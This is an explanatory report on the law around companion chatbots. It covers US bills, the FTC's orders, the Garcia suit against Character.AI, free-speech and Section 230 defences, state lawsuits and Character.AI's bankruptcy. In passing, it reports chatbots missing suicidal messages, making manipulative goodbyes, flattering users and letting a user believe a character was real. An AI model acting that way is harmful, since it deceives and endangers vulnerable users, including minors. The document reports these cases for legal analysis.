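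### Congress, the FTC and attempts to override the states

The United States has no federal law specifically on companion chatbots. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require operators to verify every user's age, and have chatbots disclose at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes that they aren't human. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

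In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, how they earn money from them and what they do to protect children. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC can use the answers for a public report or a later investigation, but the orders don't mean any company broke the law.

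Some federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the challenges would rest on interstate commerce and free speech, and the order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules.

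Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order can't override a state law. This order also told officials to exempt child-safety laws from the federal override they were to propose, although that exemption doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over those laws. Operators in New York must comply with the state's new law from 1 January unless a court blocks it.

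## Who is liable when an AI character harms a user?

The company that runs an AI character can be liable for harm the character does, but the main American test case settled before a jury could decide whether Character.AI had caused a boy's death. Most of the new state rules on chatbot design start in 2027, so families whose children came to harm earlier have to rely mainly on older law. Details differ between states, but there are three main kinds of claim:

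| Claim | What the claimant must show | How it might apply to Corvin |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused an injury, often even if the maker was careful | The app had no working age check |
| Negligence | The operator owed the user a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury | Staff knew that Corvin missed suicidal messages and released him anyway |
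| Consumer protection | A business practice was unfair or deceptive; private claimants usually also need a loss | The operator advertised Corvin as safe for 12-year-olds |

To prove that a design was defective, a family often has to show that a safer one was practical. A competitor's product can help show this. For example, the wellbeing app Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes in the audit of companion apps, which suggests that other companies could have avoided them too.

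### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Causation is usually the hardest thing to prove after a suicide. The family has to show that the person would probably have lived without the defect or carelessness, and statistics alone will rarely show this. Suppose that 13 in every 100,000 users of a defective companion die by suicide each year, compared with 10 in 100,000 similar people who use a safer one. The defect would account for three of the 13 deaths, or 23%, so any one of those deaths would probably have happened anyway. The defect would have to more than double the risk, to over 20 in 100,000, for statistics alone to meet the standard. No study has measured such a risk for companion chatbots.

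A family therefore needs evidence about the particular person who was harmed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Megan Garcia cited a journal entry in which her son, Sewell Setzer, wrote that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A defence lawyer could point to Setzer's diagnosed anxiety and mood disorder. Garcia could reply that the app had caused or worsened both, and that his therapist blamed social media only because nobody had told the therapist about Character.AI.

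Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal link between the death and someone else's negligence. There are exceptions, including, in some jurisdictions, when the death was foreseeable. Chat logs could help families show this, since an operator that stored a young user's suicidal messages will struggle to argue that there was no sign of danger.

It can also be hard to prove that a missing AI label caused the harm. If a girl already knew that Corvin was software, her parents would have to explain how a label saying so could have saved her. The argument is much stronger for someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who repeatedly asked whether Big sis Billie was real. A warning to parents might also have helped more than one to the child. Character.AI's app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, according to Garcia's complaint, and a parent who relied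 on that rating had little reason to look at the chats.

The European Union's revised product liability directive makes some of this easier for claimants. It covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

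### What the judge decided in Garcia

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a valid claim. Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 therefore didn't establish what happened to Setzer or why.

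| Question | Her answer in May 2025 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about its design | Whether the design was defective |
| Is the chatbot's output speech? | She was "not prepared" to hold that it was | The answer on fuller evidence |
| Can the company rely on its users' right to receive speech? | Yes | Whether the output was speech at all |
| Can the case against Google continue? | Yes | Whether Google knew of a defect and helped |
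| Can Garcia sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress? | No | – |

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the ruling's central distinction, that the app counted as a product where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

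This distinction is clear for an age check, a time limit or an alert to parents, because the operator could add any of them without changing Corvin's replies. It is much less clear for sycophancy. A company makes a design decision when it trains a model on people's ratings, but the result is visible only in what the model writes. If a girl sues because Corvin told her that her friends don't deserve her, her lawyer will blame the training, and the operator's lawyer will say that the claim is about Corvin's words. Courts will probably have to settle many such disputes one feature at a time.

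### Google's role

Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in a company and selling it computing services didn't make Google responsible for the app. Garcia alleged a closer connection, and her complaint suggests that the model behind Character.AI began at Google. Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology, and rehired both founders.

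Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective, so she allowed the aiding and abetting claim against Google to continue. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she couldn't yet consider any evidence of what Google had done to fix the problem. The inference seems generous to Garcia, because a general worry about one model in 2021 is weak evidence that Google knew of a particular fault in another company's app two years later, though internal emails might have shown more.

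### The settlement

Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's, according to court documents mentioned in Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), which covers a related case. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that the terms are confidential and that Conway then dismissed the Garcia case.

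A settlement is not a finding of fault. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and make its internal emails public. The settlement also left the legal questions unanswered. In June 2025 the company sought permission for an immediate appeal on its users' right to receive information (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025), but no appeals court ruled before the case ended. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, although they may find it persuasive.

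### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in private lawsuits. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, supports the company's argument that the amendment should bar Garcia's suit, as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Unlike Osbourne's song, which was the same for every listener, Corvin's next line is a response to what one girl has just told him.

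Garcia argued that words are speech only if a human intends to communicate something through them. According to the National Constitution Center, her lawyers relied on a case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners had fought a business licence requirement in Augusta, Georgia. The appeals court in that case doubted that Blackie had free-speech rights. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC, also filed a brief arguing that the chatbot's output wasn't protected.

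The opposing argument is that people express themselves through chatbots. EFF, a digital rights group, says the output can reflect choices by both developers and users. It also points to a serious danger, which is that without free speech protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, adds that treating output as unprotected would discourage companies from developing chatbots.

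Conway wanted the company to better explain how a chatbot's words are connected to the people behind it. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, she compared chatbots with video games, whose human creators speak to players through the characters, and wasn't convinced that chatbots communicate in the same way. Futurism quotes her as saying that the company "fail[ed] to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech."

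The company argued that users have a right to receive Corvin's replies whether or not the character has any rights, just as a reader can have a right to a book whose author is dead or foreign. Conway let the company make that argument on its users' behalf, but it still had to convince her that the replies were speech.

At least some output probably deserves protection, particularly in a story that a user is helping to write, but that wouldn't make operators immune. States can restrict minors' access to sexual material that adults may lawfully see, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But in 2011 the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, which suggests that a ban on violent role-play with Corvin would be harder to defend than a ban on sexual role-play.

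### Are labels easier to defend than bans?

A short, factual label is probably much easier to defend in court than limits on what characters can write. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The label "Corvin is an AI" is factual and hard to dispute. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to meet a stricter test, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. New York's rule against characters that claim human emotions could face that test if a court decides the output is speech.

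The law also limits which labels a state can require. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected a California notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because their advertisements might have had to carry it in up to 13 languages. A notice after every message from Corvin could fail for a similar reason. *Zauderer* was also about advertising, so a court might apply a stricter test to a notice inside a work of fiction. A label on the profile or at the start of a chat avoids most of these problems.

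A label saying "Corvin may make you lonelier" would be harder to defend because the evidence is disputed. In 2024 a federal appeals court largely blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on how their services might harm children, because the rule required them to give opinions on a contested subject. Periodic reminders fall in between. They are factual, but a state would struggle to prove that repeating the fact reduces dependence.

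### Does Section 230 protect chatbot operators?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service isn't treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create or develop.

Two rulings by the federal appeals court for the western states suggest how courts might decide liability for AI characters. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the court held that a flat-sharing site could be liable for questions it made users answer about sex and family status, but not for what they wrote in an open comments box. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), it let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because the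 claim was about Snap's own design and didn't depend on anyone's posts.

Neither case involved a chatbot, but together they suggest that Section 230 is a weak defence for Corvin's replies, because the operator's own model writes them. The defence would be stronger for the persona if a user had written it, because that text resembles an ordinary post. Many claims will involve both the persona and the replies. For example, a user may describe Corvin as cruel, and the model then generates the specific cruel things he says to a 13-year-old.

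Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app wasn't a product, so that case isn't an example. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies will remain partly open until appeals courts rule on it.

### What states can do that families cannot

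State attorneys general can sue without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Several began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's suit, according to *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, in what *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case by any state.

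In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's Office names the company and both founders as defendants, but not Google. The state alleges that they promised safety for children while releasing a dangerous product without adequate age checks, filters or parental controls. As evidence against Shazeer, one of the founders, it cites a 2023 interview in which he described wanting to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". The remark shows that he was in a hurry, but not that he knew children would get hurt.

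In a separate claim, Kentucky alleges that the company reused people's data to train its model and concealed how it used children's data, Mondaq reports. The state could win this claim even if a court ruled that everything the characters wrote was protected speech. According to State AG Report, Kentucky wants civil penalties, repayment of profits and a court order changing the company's practices. Such an order could protect children still using the app, whereas damages compensate a family after the harm is done.

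States have also sued over general-purpose chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. The state wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight states sued OpenAI that October. Stan had already counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against the company in June, so OpenAI may well be the defendant in the first important appeal. It is also much richer than Character.AI.

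### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer.

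The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media found in a court declaration by the chief executive. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026, the company spent an average of about $7 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff. It would have been losing money even without the lawsuits, although legal trouble may have made investors less willing to keep funding the losses.

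Two buyers have won parts of the business, subject to the court's approval:

- Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would get the app, the brand, the models and the adult accounts. Its bid of over $32 million includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).
- Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with some of the company's own legal claims.

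Smirks and Pangs was created on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as an opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company tried to keep the people behind it secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

### The dispute over users' chats

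State attorneys general objected in November to the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that they were concerned a buyer could resell the chats and wouldn't have to honour requests to delete data.

The company has since excluded under-18 accounts, and it rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their characters. This is a reasonable answer for a woman who wants to keep talking to her companion of two years, but it doesn't settle whether the new owner could also use what she confided for advertising, or sell it if the business fails again.

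The draft contract didn't include the states' conditions, so any binding protection would probably have to come from the final contract or the court's order. Rijo reports that under the draft, a buyer would take the assets "as is", and investigations by attorneys general wouldn't count as a serious problem with the deal. The judge had earlier indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, but he has yet to rule on the sale itself.

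### What bankruptcy means for families

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Families with claims have to file them in the bankruptcy, though a district court would normally try injury or death claims instead of the bankruptcy judge. States can generally continue suits that enforce public safety or consumer law, but they can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy.

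Families will probably compete with other creditors for limited funds. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. In a hypothetical case where $15 million is left for ordinary creditors owed $60 million, each would get 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would receive $1 million, though insurance might pay more. A family that settled in January but hadn't been fully paid by October could face the same problem.

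The company also wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains. If the court agrees, families will generally have to seek compensation for past harm from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. The new owner would still be responsible for its own conduct. For example, if it dropped Character.AI's voluntary ban on open-ended chat for minors in February and a child came to harm in March, the sale order shouldn't protect it.

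Some people may not discover that they have a claim until after the sale. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let drivers pursue General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a similar sale order, because they hadn't received proper notice of the sale. Parents who find their daughter's old chats next summer could try the same argument, though that ruling isn't binding in Delaware.

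Google and the founders aren't bankrupt, so they are the more promising defendants for anyone who hasn't settled. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a Chapter 11 plan can't release non-bankrupt parties from claims unless the claimants consent. But a family would still have to prove that Google or the founders were responsible for the harm, and no court has decided whether they were.

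### Would a federal duty of care help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon. It also thinks OpenAI could probably have caught the crisis failures in ChatGPT for Teens before launch if the law had required such tests. This is plausible, since outside testers found the failures with a few thousand prompts.

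The duty would make breach easier to prove. If a company's own published test showed that Corvin missed one suicidal message in three, the company could hardly claim it didn't know. Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, the duty would also apply to new designs that lawmakers hadn't thought of.

The law would have to define reasonable care more clearly, or cautious companies might exclude teenagers while careless ones risked being sued. Families suing over a death would still have to prove causation, so regulators should be able to act on a bad test result before anyone is hurt. A duty of care would also do little for families if the operator had no money to pay damages, which is a good reason to require companies that offer companions to minors to carry insurance.
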